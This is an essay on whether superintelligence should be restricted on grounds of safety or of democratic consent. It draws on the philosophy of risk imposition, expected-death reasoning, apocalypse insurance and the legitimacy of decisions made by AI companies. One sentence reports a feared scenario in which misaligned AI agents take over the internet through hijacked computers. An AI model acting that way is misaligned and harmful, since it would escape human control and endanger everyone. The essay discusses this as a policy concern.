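# Grounds for restricting powerful technologies: democratic consent and product-safety regulation

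## Safety standards and public consent as two reasons for restriction

A government can restrict a dangerous technology because it is not safe enough, or because the people it endangers have not accepted the risk. A medicines agency enforces a safety standard when it keeps an unsafe drug off the market. A town withholds consent when it votes to reject a nuclear waste store, even if engineers have certified the design.

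Both reasons appear in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on October 22, 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". They define superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The US government now uses the word far more loosely. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

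Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with signatories including Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The Statement's website has since shown 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The group is large and unusually mixed, but its five Nobel laureates do not amount to a scientific consensus and its 71,390 signatures do not amount to public consent, so it meets neither condition.

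Because the signatories join their conditions with "and", the failure of either one is enough to keep the prohibition in force. Suppose researchers came to agree that a particular design was safe and controllable, and most people still did not want it built. The prohibition would stay. It would also stay if the public were eager and the researchers divided. (Meeting both conditions would not oblige anyone to lift it, since the wording rules out lifting it earlier and promises nothing about afterwards.)

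Superhuman AI could plausibly be safe without having public consent, or have consent without being safe. The Statement's opening paragraph lists human economic obsolescence and the loss of dignity among its worries, and a machine that its owner controlled perfectly could still cause both. In the institute's own poll, 30% of US adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Proof of safety would presumably not change their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, remembers hearing colleagues there say that they needed to "sell the public" on human-level AI or people would not let them build it. A good persuasion campaign could win consent without making the technology any safer.

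The Statement's supporters emphasise different conditions. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes the Statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains in the same release that nobody building these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, quote both conditions, but the halt in their draft treaty would last only until superintelligence can be built safely, with no requirement for public buy-in. The organisers of a 2015 summit on human gene editing had already set much the same two conditions for making heritable changes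 to DNA.

### The terms

A *ground* is a reason that would justify a restriction, and an *instrument* is the legal device that imposes it, such as a ban, a licence or a treaty. When a council closes a lake to swimmers because of a sewage leak, the leak is the ground and the by-law is the instrument. The same instrument can rest on either safety or consent, so a licence requirement does not by itself show why the state imposed it. A driving licence depends on whether the applicant can control a car, whereas a licence to open a bar can depend on local consent, as it does in American counties where voters decide whether to allow bars at all.

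Much of the early dispute over the Statement was about how a ban would be implemented. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post by thezvi, one of the signatories, recounts the objections of the policy analyst Dean Ball. Ball thought any concrete version of the prohibition would be unpleasant to sign, because enforcing it would take a global body with almost unchecked power. He also could not see how existing research could continue under an "until proven safe" rule. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is much easier to police. He may well be right, and the difficulty of enforcement would be a serious problem for anyone drafting the law, but it would not show that superintelligence is safe or that the public has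 agreed to it.

People often use *risk* to mean an unwanted event that may or may not happen, or the probability of that event. Risk analysts usually mean the probability multiplied by some measure of severity, most often the number of deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to an American reactor safety study of 1975. *Risk imposition* is exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Someone who drops a brick from a high building without looking down imposes a risk on the people in the street, even if the brick lands on empty pavement.

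A *stake* is what a person could gain or lose from someone else's decision. A tenant, for example, has a stake in whether the landlord sells the house. *Third-party risk* is danger to people who do not make, buy or use a product, such as a pedestrian hit by a car. The pedestrian did not choose that risk, unlike a passenger who chose to get into the car. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, makes a similar distinction between the risk from a liquefied gas facility, which people tend not to choose, and the risk from eating saturated fat, which is closer to a choice. She expects more ethical controversy over the gas facility.

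Consent can be individual or collective, and much of the argument about technology depends on which kind a speaker means. *Individual consent* is the informed agreement of each person exposed to a risk, with the power to refuse. For example, a surgeon does not operate unless the patient agrees. *Democratic consent* is agreement given on behalf of a whole public through a vote, a legislature or another accountable procedure, and it binds those who disagree. When a town council sets the speed limit at 50 kilometres an hour, residents who wanted 30 still have to live with faster traffic.

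Individual consent protects people better than democratic consent, but it is impractical when a risk affects many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if everyone exposed to a risk had to agree to it, any resident could forbid anyone else to drive in the town, and citizens would end up in a stalemate. Democratic consent avoids this by overruling people who object. "Strong public buy-in" is vaguer than either, since the Statement does not specify a procedure, the majority required or which public must agree. It could mean a referendum or a series of favorable polls.

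The last two terms differ in timing. *Prior approval* is a rule that an activity may not start until an authority has found it safe enough, as when a restaurant's kitchen must pass inspection before opening. *Liability* is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Most places let people keep a dog without an inspection and make the owner pay if it bites. Under prior approval, officials have to judge a thing before anyone has much experience of it. With liability, that judgment can wait until there is more experience, but the system works only if someone is left to claim compensation and the person at fault can pay.

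### A plant beside a city

If a chemical plant has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each of a city's one million residents in any given year, the expected number of deaths is one a year.

"Expected" here means an average. If the plant harms residents independently of one another, say through a faint emission that very rarely triggers a fatal illness, then about 37 years in every hundred will pass without a death, and some years will have two or three. The same average also fits a plant that is harmless in normal operation but has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an explosion that kills the whole city. Each resident's risk and the number of expected deaths are the same in both cases, but many people would still regard the second plant as worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a standard criticism of adding up expected deaths. The method rules out preferring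 a 1-in-1,000 chance of one death to a 1-in-100,000 chance of fifty, because the first has more expected deaths (0.001 versus 0.0005).

A safety regulator would first want to know where the one-in-a-million figure came from. Engineers can count failures for a component with a long service record, but for a new type they have only expert estimates, which are far more likely to need revising. Calculations can also overstate the reliability of safety devices. If three valves each fail one time in a thousand, the chance of all three failing together seems to be one in a billion, but a single fire in the hall where they stand can destroy all three. Once satisfied with the figure, the regulator compares it with an *acceptable-risk level*, the probability of harm below which an activity may go ahead. The plant passes if that level is one in 100,000 a year and fails if it is one in ten million. Somebody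 has to choose the level, because no measurement supplies it. The calculation need not include the residents' opinion of the plant.

A court would usually consider the plant after a death. It would have to decide whether the plant caused the death, whether the operator is liable for any harm or only for harm caused by carelessness, and how much the loss is worth. With the faint emission, the claim could fail because several thousand people die each year in a city of a million, and one extra case of a common illness would be nearly impossible to pick out. With the explosion, the cause would be obvious, but there might be no surviving claimants and no operator able to pay. Residents could also ask a court to stop the plant before anyone had died. The judge would then need the regulator's evidence and would have to decide whether putting people at risk wrongs them even if they have not been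 hurt.

Residents voting on the plant also need to know the probability of an accident. A lifetime figure may mean more to them, since a risk of one in a million a year adds up to about 1 in 12,500 over eighty years. They also have reason to ask about things a safety file can leave out, such as who gets the jobs, who buys the product, and whether the plant could be built somewhere less populated. Someone first has to decide who votes, because the villagers downwind may live outside the city boundary, and the city's children are exposed to the risk but can't vote. Suppose all million residents could vote and the plant won by 600,000 to 400,000. The city would have given democratic consent, but 400,000 people would face a risk they had individually refused.

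The regulator and the voters could easily reach opposite conclusions without either being mistaken. Voters might reject a plant that passed every safety test if the profits would go elsewhere, or approve one that failed if their city needed jobs.

### Why AI raises the question

Some leaders of AI companies call the systems they are building potentially catastrophic. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also concedes that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures, a passage quoted in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Lawyers write such passages partly to protect a company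 from later lawsuits, so the passages are weak evidence of the size of the danger. But executives have said similar things where no securities law required it. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Even the low end is a hundred thousand times the imaginary plant's yearly figure, though the comparison is rough because Amodei's estimate is a personal judgement with no failure records behind it and is not a yearly rate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers' choices can make the risks very small, and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Transformer reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had dismissed the existential risk altogether by October 2025.

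People who never use these systems would share the harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Compensating victims afterwards might be impossible. The prospectus warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophe. That shifts attention to prevention, and Amodei's essay includes both grounds for restriction. He wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken the time to make their models safe, and he writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks who should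 set the pace and whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. In the United States, it largely does for now. Six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 in which, Basu reported, they agreed to outside evaluators and board oversight. Trump praised the arrangement as "tremendous self-policing".

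## Whether people have a right not to be put at risk

People who complain about an industry policing itself usually assume that companies owe something to the people they endanger, even if the feared accident never happens. That assumption needs defending, because nobody is injured if the accident doesn't happen.

Defenders of a right not to be put at risk usually cite a case of Russian roulette. A man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, argues that the man has done more than behave badly, because his act has the usual marks of infringing someone's rights. No amount of fun could justify it, and it would be permissible for a bystander to stop him by force and for a court to punish him. Rowe,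 in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, gives a more everyday example, in which a drunk driver narrowly misses a pedestrian who never notices the car.

Philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour has also been harmed. Claire Finkelstein thinks that a risk is itself a harm, and Stephen Perry thinks it is not. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) explains Perry's reasons with an example in which a quarter of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work fall seriously ill. On Perry's view, no individual worker has a 25% risk. Each man either has the constitution that makes the toxin dangerous or lacks it, and the 25% reflects ignorance about which men have it. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, also thinks that a game of roulette does not harm a victim who never discovers it. But Perry and Thomson both accept that imposing a risk can be wrong, so the claim against it does not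 depend on whether risk is itself a harm.

### The problem of paralysis

A right never to be put at risk by others would forbid almost everything. A woman who makes toast could start a fire that kills the man next door, though Smith puts the chance at something like one in billions. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Nozick (1974) asked how small a probability of harm must be before imposing it stops violating anyone's rights, and found no principled answer. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, calls the difficulty the "Paralysis Problem". Thomson imagines a man who clears his land and throws a log onto the highway. A neighbour who walks to work that way might trip over it, and so might a man in Hong Kong that day, since he could change his plans, fly home and go for a walk. Thomson would prefer a theory on which the log-thrower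 has not infringed the rights of everyone who might conceivably have come along.

The simplest repair is to set a threshold, so that people have a right only against risks above, say, one in 500,000. Smith describes two cases that count against this. In one, the roulette player picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance of death is one in 600,000, below the threshold, but a bystander could surely still stop him. In the other, which Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man needs to dispose of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond shared with one neighbour, she has a 1-in-1,000 chance of harmful exposure. If he tips it into a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. A threshold between those figures would forbid the pond and permit the river, even though using the river carries a 63% chance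 of harming at least one person.

Nozick considered a subtler threshold, based on the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, but saw no way to justify any particular value. Believers in natural rights have traditionally held that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Because they set no minimum for certain harms, they have no basis for deriving one for possible harms. Nozick also noticed that many acts can each fall below the threshold but together create a serious danger. Banning them all would be needlessly strict, and allowing some would require an authority to choose which. Holm concludes that the paralysis problem looks fatal to the right unless someone can adequately explain where the threshold lies. Regulators routinely choose numerical limits, but they cannot derive them from the right itself.

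Nozick also considered compensation as an alternative to prohibition. A society can ban a risky act, allow it if the agent pays the people who are actually harmed, or allow it if the agent pays everyone put at risk. Paying only those harmed is much cheaper to administer, but it works badly for acts that people dread. A man who hears that a stranger may break his arm next month, and will pay him $2,000 if he does, will spend the month afraid. If the attack never comes, he gets nothing for his fear. Death is a harder case because the victim can no longer be paid. Nozick suggests that a person could sell, while alive, the right to any payment due on his death, but he admits that this would not fully compensate anyone who died. Some people who put others at risk could never afford to compensate them. Holm finds serious practical problems with both compensation and thresholds.

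McCarthy holds that people have a right against every risk, however small, but that this right is not absolute. Other rights also give way in emergencies. A person who will die without a drug may take it from a neighbour's stockpile if there is no time to ask. He infringes her property right, but with sufficient justification. Thomson, who did not herself accept a right against risk, had already distinguished infringing a right from violating it, which means infringing it without sufficient justification. On McCarthy's view, the woman making toast likewise infringes her neighbour's right and is justified in doing so. Critics call this the "cheapening of rights", objecting that a right has little value if somebody's wish for toast is enough to justify infringing it.

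McCarthy also has to explain why roulette with 100,000 revolvers is so much worse than making toast. He points to intention, because the roulette player means to impose a risk and the toast-maker does not. Smith replies with the case of a man with a broken toaster who is offered a slice of toast if he plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour. This man wants only the toast, but his act is hardly any better than the original player's. Thomson explains why roulette is wrong without appealing to a right against risk. In her view, it is wrong because the player imposed a high risk of death and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible. She treats the log differently because the risk to any one walker is small. She thinks the wrong there depends mainly on the law against dumping, which exists partly because the danger would rise steeply if everybody could leave debris on the road.

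Another approach starts from the fact that most people who face the risk of traffic also impose it. The legal philosopher Charles Fried proposed that people would agree to a pool of normal risks, in which each may endanger others a little in return for letting them do the same. Nozick objected that a child who dies from one of those risks has had no comparable benefit from the pool. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, considers several rules for exchanging risks. A rule that allowed any risk with a greater total benefit would let a factory endanger its neighbours for the profit of people elsewhere. Requiring that each person benefit from each risk she faces would stop all traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's drive. Hansson therefore looks at the whole system of exchanges, in which a woman may put up with fumes from a factory whose product she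 never buys while people in another town put up with fumes from one whose product she does buy.

Such a system could still make everyone slightly better off while putting most of the danger on a lower class of workers. Hansson therefore ends with the rule that nobody should face a risk unless it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This rule explains better than a threshold does why driving is acceptable, but it applies to whole systems, and a state has to decide about particular plants. The benefits of modern industry are so large that everyone might still be better off overall if one more plant were added that was useless and dangerous. Steigleder tries to avoid this problem by separating a practice from the acts within it. He argues that a developed market economy needs financial markets, but that this does not justify every risk that traders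 impose on other people.

Smith's own proposal is that whether a risk counts as high depends on how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much extra explanation it would need, as well as on its probability. If the neighbour died at roulette, the death would need no extra explanation, however many revolvers the player had to choose from, because the bullet had to be in one of them. If the neighbour died because of toast, people would ask about the wiring, and why nobody put out the fire or raised the alarm. Smith thinks that people have a right against acts whose normal outcomes include their being harmed, so roulette infringes the neighbour's right but making toast does not. On this view, dumping the chemical in the river infringes a million people's rights, provided that each of them could get a harmful dose through ordinary variation in the water.

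Smith's proposal is harder to accept when safeguards make harm abnormal but still probable. Suppose a high fence and trespass laws keep people away from the river, but so many live downstream that there is still a 63% chance that somebody will get past the fence and be poisoned. Smith accepts that dumping the chemical there might infringe nobody's rights, and he admits that some people will balk at this. The same worry applies to the chemical plant from the previous section, where an explosion that required three valves to fail would be abnormal. On Smith's test, the operator might therefore endanger a whole city without infringing anyone's rights.

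Contractualists ask whether anybody could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. In practice this often means choosing the option that makes the strongest individual complaint as small as possible. If they judge the plant in advance, each resident can complain only of a one-in-a-million chance of death, whereas a worker who would certainly lose her job if the plant closed may have a stronger complaint, so the plant can run. But the verdict would be the same with a billion people nearby, because contractualists don't add complaints together. Smith notes that this kind of test also goes wrong when a risk is spread over many people. It would favour the river over the pond, since nobody downstream faces more than a one-in-a-million chance. If contractualists wait until after a death, the victim's complaint outweighs the loss of any job, and the problem of paralysis returns. Hansson also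 doubts appeals to what people would agree to in an imaginary negotiation, because cautious people and gamblers would choose by different rules and he thinks nobody has shown that they would agree.

### When everyone dies together

The plant with the faint emission and the plant that might blow up the whole city pose the same risk to each resident, and each has an average toll of one death a year. But the standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly toll tends to stray from its average, is about one death for the emission and about 1,000 for the explosion. Over a thousand years, the emission would almost certainly kill about 1,000 people, while the explosive plant would have a 99.9% chance of killing nobody.

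A resident who cares only about her own survival has no reason to prefer either plant. Concern for her family may not give her one either. For a married couple, the yearly chance that both die is one in a trillion with the emission and one in a million with the explosion. But the chance that only one of them dies, leaving the other to grieve, is about two in a million with the emission and zero with the explosion.

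Hansson gives part of the reason for treating the explosion differently. Counting expected deaths makes sense for car safety because there are enough accidents for chance to average out, so the policy with fewer expected deaths will almost surely have fewer actual ones. Chance does not average out for a rare catastrophe. For a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life, he argues, it could not do so even if people made every decision by counting expected deaths. This weakens the case for calling the two plants equal, but does not by itself make the explosion worse. Steigleder goes further and gives catastrophic risks "special moral weight". He would tolerate somewhat too much restriction to avoid them, though he does not argue for this at length.

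A better argument is that the emission leaves survivors, who can close the plant, look after orphans and keep the city going. They can also discover that the engineers were wrong. If the true risk were a hundred times the estimate, the emission would kill about a hundred people a year, and doctors might well notice. The chance of an explosion would be one in 10,000 a year, so residents would learn almost nothing from fifty years without one. An explosion would also destroy the city itself, including institutions and a way of life that outlast any individual. The two plants probably infringe each resident's right to the same degree, but running the explosive one seems the greater wrong, because a single failure would destroy the city and kill everyone who could repair the damage.

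### The Faust parameter

Probabilities of harm become hard to interpret when the community at risk is the whole human species. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström then asks what probability of human extinction would be acceptable in releasing a new AI model. It cannot be zero, because even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. But with eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

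Häggström gives the 8,000 expected deaths very serious weight but does not think they settle the matter. Pascal's Wager also multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous stake, arguing that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet, and decision theorists still disagree about whether this method is sound. The expected loss also depends on whether future people are counted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future, and including them raises the expected loss from 8,000 lives to 10 billion. On some of his larger estimates, even a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of extinction would mean trillions of expected deaths, and nobody could justify crossing a street. Häggström has come to see future generations as an impractical detour in arguments about AI, because the people alive now are reason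 enough to act.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, describes his "Faust parameter" as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that it "might be as high as 0.02". Some readers mistook this for a forecast. When pressed for a forecast, he also gave about 2%, as the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. The forecast was rough, and in *On being wrong about AI* he joked that he had taken the geometric mean of 50%, which his most worried friends might consider sane, and 0.1%, which everybody else might.

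Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to one release at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for its successor and for every competitor's model too. Suppose each release carries an independent 2% risk of extinction. The chance of surviving *n* releases is then 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below half at the 35th release, when it is 49.3% and humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive. To keep the total risk of 35 releases to 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

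Independence is a strong assumption. If the risk from every release depended on the same unknown fact, such as whether a shared training method produces obedient systems, 35 releases might be hardly more dangerous than one. Later models would also be more capable, so the risk from each could grow. In either case, a limit has to cover the whole series of releases.

A Faust parameter also reflects only the risk that the person stating it would accept. Aaronson may be willing to take a 2% chance of dying to learn the answers to the great questions, but a catastrophe would also kill his neighbours, who may not accept that risk.

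### Apocalypse insurance

Libertarians, though usually wary of restricting business, have their own reason to object when one person risks another's life. Nate Soares, co-author of a 2025 book warning that superintelligence would kill everyone, argues that free-market principles would require AI developers to buy "apocalypse insurance". A factory owner who fills a neighbour's air with lead dust should pay for the damage, and people who might cause more damage than they can afford to repair should insure against it. For example, if a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times their wealth, each could put a tenth of that wealth into a pool, which would cover the average loss. Soares regards taking such risks without insurance as a kind of theft, because the risk-taker keeps the gains if all goes well and leaves other people with the losses if it does not.

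Ordinary liability insurance would be useless against extinction. Nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer could sell cover very cheaply. Soares therefore wants developers to pay in advance, to every person they endanger, for the risk itself. This is Nozick's option of compensating everyone exposed to a risk. Nozick pointed out that people could pool such payments to look after whoever came to harm, but pooling would also fail in an extinction, because there would be no survivors to look after.

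Suppose, for illustration, that everyone would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death. A developer imposing that risk on eight billion people would owe $80 billion, which a very rich company might be able to raise. At the same rate, a 1% risk would require $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion in total, which is several times what the world economy produces in a year. A developer that could not pay would have to stop. Nozick reaches a similar conclusion about a manufacturer who wants to use a very risky process that will be harmless if things go well. He thinks the neighbours don't owe the manufacturer compensation for profits lost because he is forbidden to use it.

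The scheme would be very hard to run. Someone would have to estimate the probability, and estimates of the danger from AI differ by orders of magnitude. Some people would also refuse any sum. If developers could pay them anyway and proceed, those people would lose the protection without having agreed to the price. If developers could not, each of those people would have a veto. Soares does not expect any government to adopt the idea, and he favours a worldwide shutdown enforced by states.

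### What a person at risk can claim

None of the revised versions of the right would let one resident close the plant just by objecting. Even Häggström, who wants democratic consent for advanced AI, does not propose giving every person a veto. But people with a stake in someone else's decision do have a claim to protection and to a justification. Steigleder describes a right not to be exposed to a risk of serious harm without sufficient reasons. He says governments have a duty to control dangers such as traffic pollution because individuals can do little about them.

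Hansson holds that a plant's operator must justify the risk to each resident exposed to it, not just show that the plant's total benefits exceed its total risks. If the operator cannot, the state has a reason to stop him before anyone is hurt. Häggström applies the same burden to AI developers, who he thinks should have to show before a release that the risk is small. A resident may still refuse a risk that the operator has justified, but closing the plant because she alone refuses would also decide the matter for 999,999 other people, some of whom may depend on it for work.

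## The argument from democratic consent

A patient with no medical expertise has the right to veto an operation that many expert physicians want to perform, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes. But the patient usually decides only what happens to her own body. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, calls scale one of the most prominent differences between medical and technological practice. A doctor typically treats one patient at a time, while a new technology can affect a whole population at once.

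### Why individual consent does not scale

Ethicists have tried to extend informed consent from medicine to engineering projects, land use and business. Hansson thinks the attempt fails. Giving everyone a veto would block large projects, just as it would block driving in a town. If each person in a city of a million is independently 99.999% likely to agree, the chance that they all agree is about one in 22,000. Without a veto, the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", in a phrase Häggström quotes, and Hansson denies that this is informed consent.

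Hansson also objects that a request for consent only lets the public accept or reject a finished proposal. Residents who may only say yes or no to a chemical plant on the river, for example, cannot suggest another site or a process without the toxic ingredient. He does think a company can seek informed consent from individual customers and employees.

Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, makes the difficulty worse. If a government sprayed sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reduce sunlight, nobody on Earth could opt out. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of rules for governing geoengineering, researchers should "notify, consult, and ideally obtain the prior informed consent of" the people affected. Wong explains in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that this is hard because researchers cannot ask future generations and can hardly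 inform anyone properly about effects they don't yet understand.

Wong considers two substitutes for asking people. Officials could infer consent from conduct, for instance by finding that people already accept another technology with a similar level of risk. That assumes that the risks of different technologies can be measured on one scale, and that people's choices as shoppers show what they would accept as citizens. It would also let the experts who measure the risks decide for everyone else. Alternatively, officials could work out what people would agree to under fair conditions. But nobody would actually have agreed to anything, and if the fairness of the conditions justifies the decision, the hypothetical agreement adds no further justification.

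Wong argues that the kind of consent a person demands depends on the kind of democracy she believes in. Someone who thinks citizens should deliberate and decide for themselves will want their explicit agreement, while someone content with elected representatives may be satisfied if people accept the institutions that decide. Wong does not choose between these views. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, three writers on geoengineering whom he discusses, moved from the first towards the second. In 2009 they wanted informed consent for climate experiments. By 2013 they had replaced it with a requirement that the decision come from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights.

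Häggström makes a similar argument about AI. He concedes that the medical model does not suit projects that affect whole societies, but he denies that this frees AI companies to proceed without "democratically legitimate collective consent". He expects the companies' plans to wreak havoc in every sector of the labour market, even if the plans succeed and nobody dies. He thinks going ahead without such consent looks like an injustice against everyone.

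### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. People whom others expose to grave risk have a claim to a say in the decision.
2. Where individual vetoes are impossible, people exercise that say democratically.
3. No public has agreed in this way to the development of superintelligence.
4. Until a public has agreed, the state may restrict the technology.

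None of the premises requires the technology to have failed a safety test, but the argument still needs some evidence about safety because premise 1 covers only grave risks. A company selling a new kind of stapler could reasonably reply that the argument does not apply to it, but that reply would be harder to defend for an AI company that publicly warns of catastrophe.

### Whether a private company needs a mandate

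A government needs the consent of the governed because it can tax, conscript and imprison people, and a private company can do none of these things. A bakery does not need public consent to open, and people who dislike its bread can buy bread elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an AI company has to obey the law and find customers but does not need a public mandate, so premise 1 is false.

Consumer choice gives people less protection from dangers they cannot avoid by buying a different product. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, describe how residents of Chandler, Arizona, reacted in 2018 to the self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. Some slashed the cars' tyres, threw rocks at them or waved guns at them. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His parents had bought nothing from Google, and the family complained that the company "didn't ask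 us if we wanted to be part of their beta test".

Maheshwari and Nyholm think the family had a complaint about power as well as about danger. They draw on the republican tradition in philosophy, where freedom means not being at another person's mercy. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her life at will and with impunity. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to Roman thought, in which a free person had legally secured independence "regardless of the wishes of others". A company that decides alone which dangers its neighbours must live with has some of the master's power, even if it drives carefully.

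The power to endanger everybody is like the power to make law in that it affects people who never agreed to it and have no practical way to escape it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that corporate AI projects face significant legitimacy problems "after a certain stage of development", once a private actor is making decisions that could affect humanity as a whole.

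The charge of domination is very broad. People who play frisbee in a park also put strangers at slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that such games may involve a little domination, which the benefits outweigh. Critics who say McCarthy trivializes rights will probably think this answer trivializes domination. There is also a dispute about whether non-domination is the right ideal. Pettit reports that the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who is sympathetic to republicanism, has challenged the role it gives non-domination in deciding what the state should do for its citizens. Premise 1 can withstand both objections, because it concerns only grave risks and requires only the modest claim that nobody should hold unchecked power to impose them.

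However, power can be checked without a vote. Arizona's elected government had welcomed the tests, and companies had moved there from California to avoid stricter rules. If an agency could have halted the trials and courts could have made Google pay for injuries, the company could no longer have acted with impunity, even though nobody would have consulted the family. Maheshwari and Nyholm recommend giving people at risk a role in decisions but don't specify what form it should take. Premise 2 therefore needs separate support.

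### From a veto to a vote

Plato thought democracy was a mistake because the sick go to a physician, and people who need to be governed should go to someone able to govern. If he was right, a panel of engineers should decide about the plant and a panel of computer scientists about superintelligence. But in modern medicine, the patient decides whether to have an operation. The doctor knows more about the operation, but how much pain or danger is worth enduring for a longer life is not a medical fact.

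Experts on human extinction also bring their own values to their work. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) examine the field's dominant approach, which they call "techno-utopian". Its best-known definition of an existential catastrophe, by Nick Bostrom, covers both extinction and a future in which humanity survives for a billion years but never reaches the highest feasible level of technology. Most people would presumably think extinction was much worse. This disagreement greatly affects how much danger seems acceptable. Someone who thinks that permanent stagnation is as bad as extinction, and that refusing to build superintelligence would guarantee stagnation, should accept almost any risk to build it, while someone content with the stagnant future should accept hardly any.

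Cremer and Kemp argue that it is undemocratic, and risky, to let the beliefs of a small and powerful minority shape the study of a danger to everyone. They do not infer that the techno-utopians are wrong, since an unusual belief may be true. Their point about researchers applies with more force to whoever decides whether to build the technology. No laboratory test could measure how bad stagnation would be, which is a good reason to let the public decide which risks are worth taking while experts estimate the probabilities.

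A vote is still a poor substitute for a veto, because it exposes the losing side to a risk they voted against. This is probably why Morrow and his colleagues wanted institutions that both represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Premise 2 is more plausible if the losing side keeps some protection, such as a limit on how much risk the majority may approve.

Whoever chooses the question put to the public also has a good deal of power over the answer. *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any cognitive function at least as well as the median human. Lazar and Pascal welcome companies' efforts to collect the public's views, but insist that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". A company that invites comments on how its model should behave has already decided to build the model.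 Lazar and Pascal think that public debate has dealt too much with guardrails and not enough with whether people want AGI at all, and they call for a democratic "greenlight". Hansson makes the same complaint about finished proposals, and it implies that a vote held when the system is ready for release would come too late.

### Whether the public has already agreed

Häggström's standard for consent is elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he wrote that "we have none of this". But hardly any technology would meet this standard, and neither would most laws. Defenders of the AI companies can say that the public also consents in less formal ways, and that it has done so for AI.

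One of those ways is using the product. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* cites OpenAI's own figures, which put ChatGPT at 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than a billion monthly users by June. Most of them signed up voluntarily and evidently find the product useful. A government that proposed to take it away would have to consider what they would lose.

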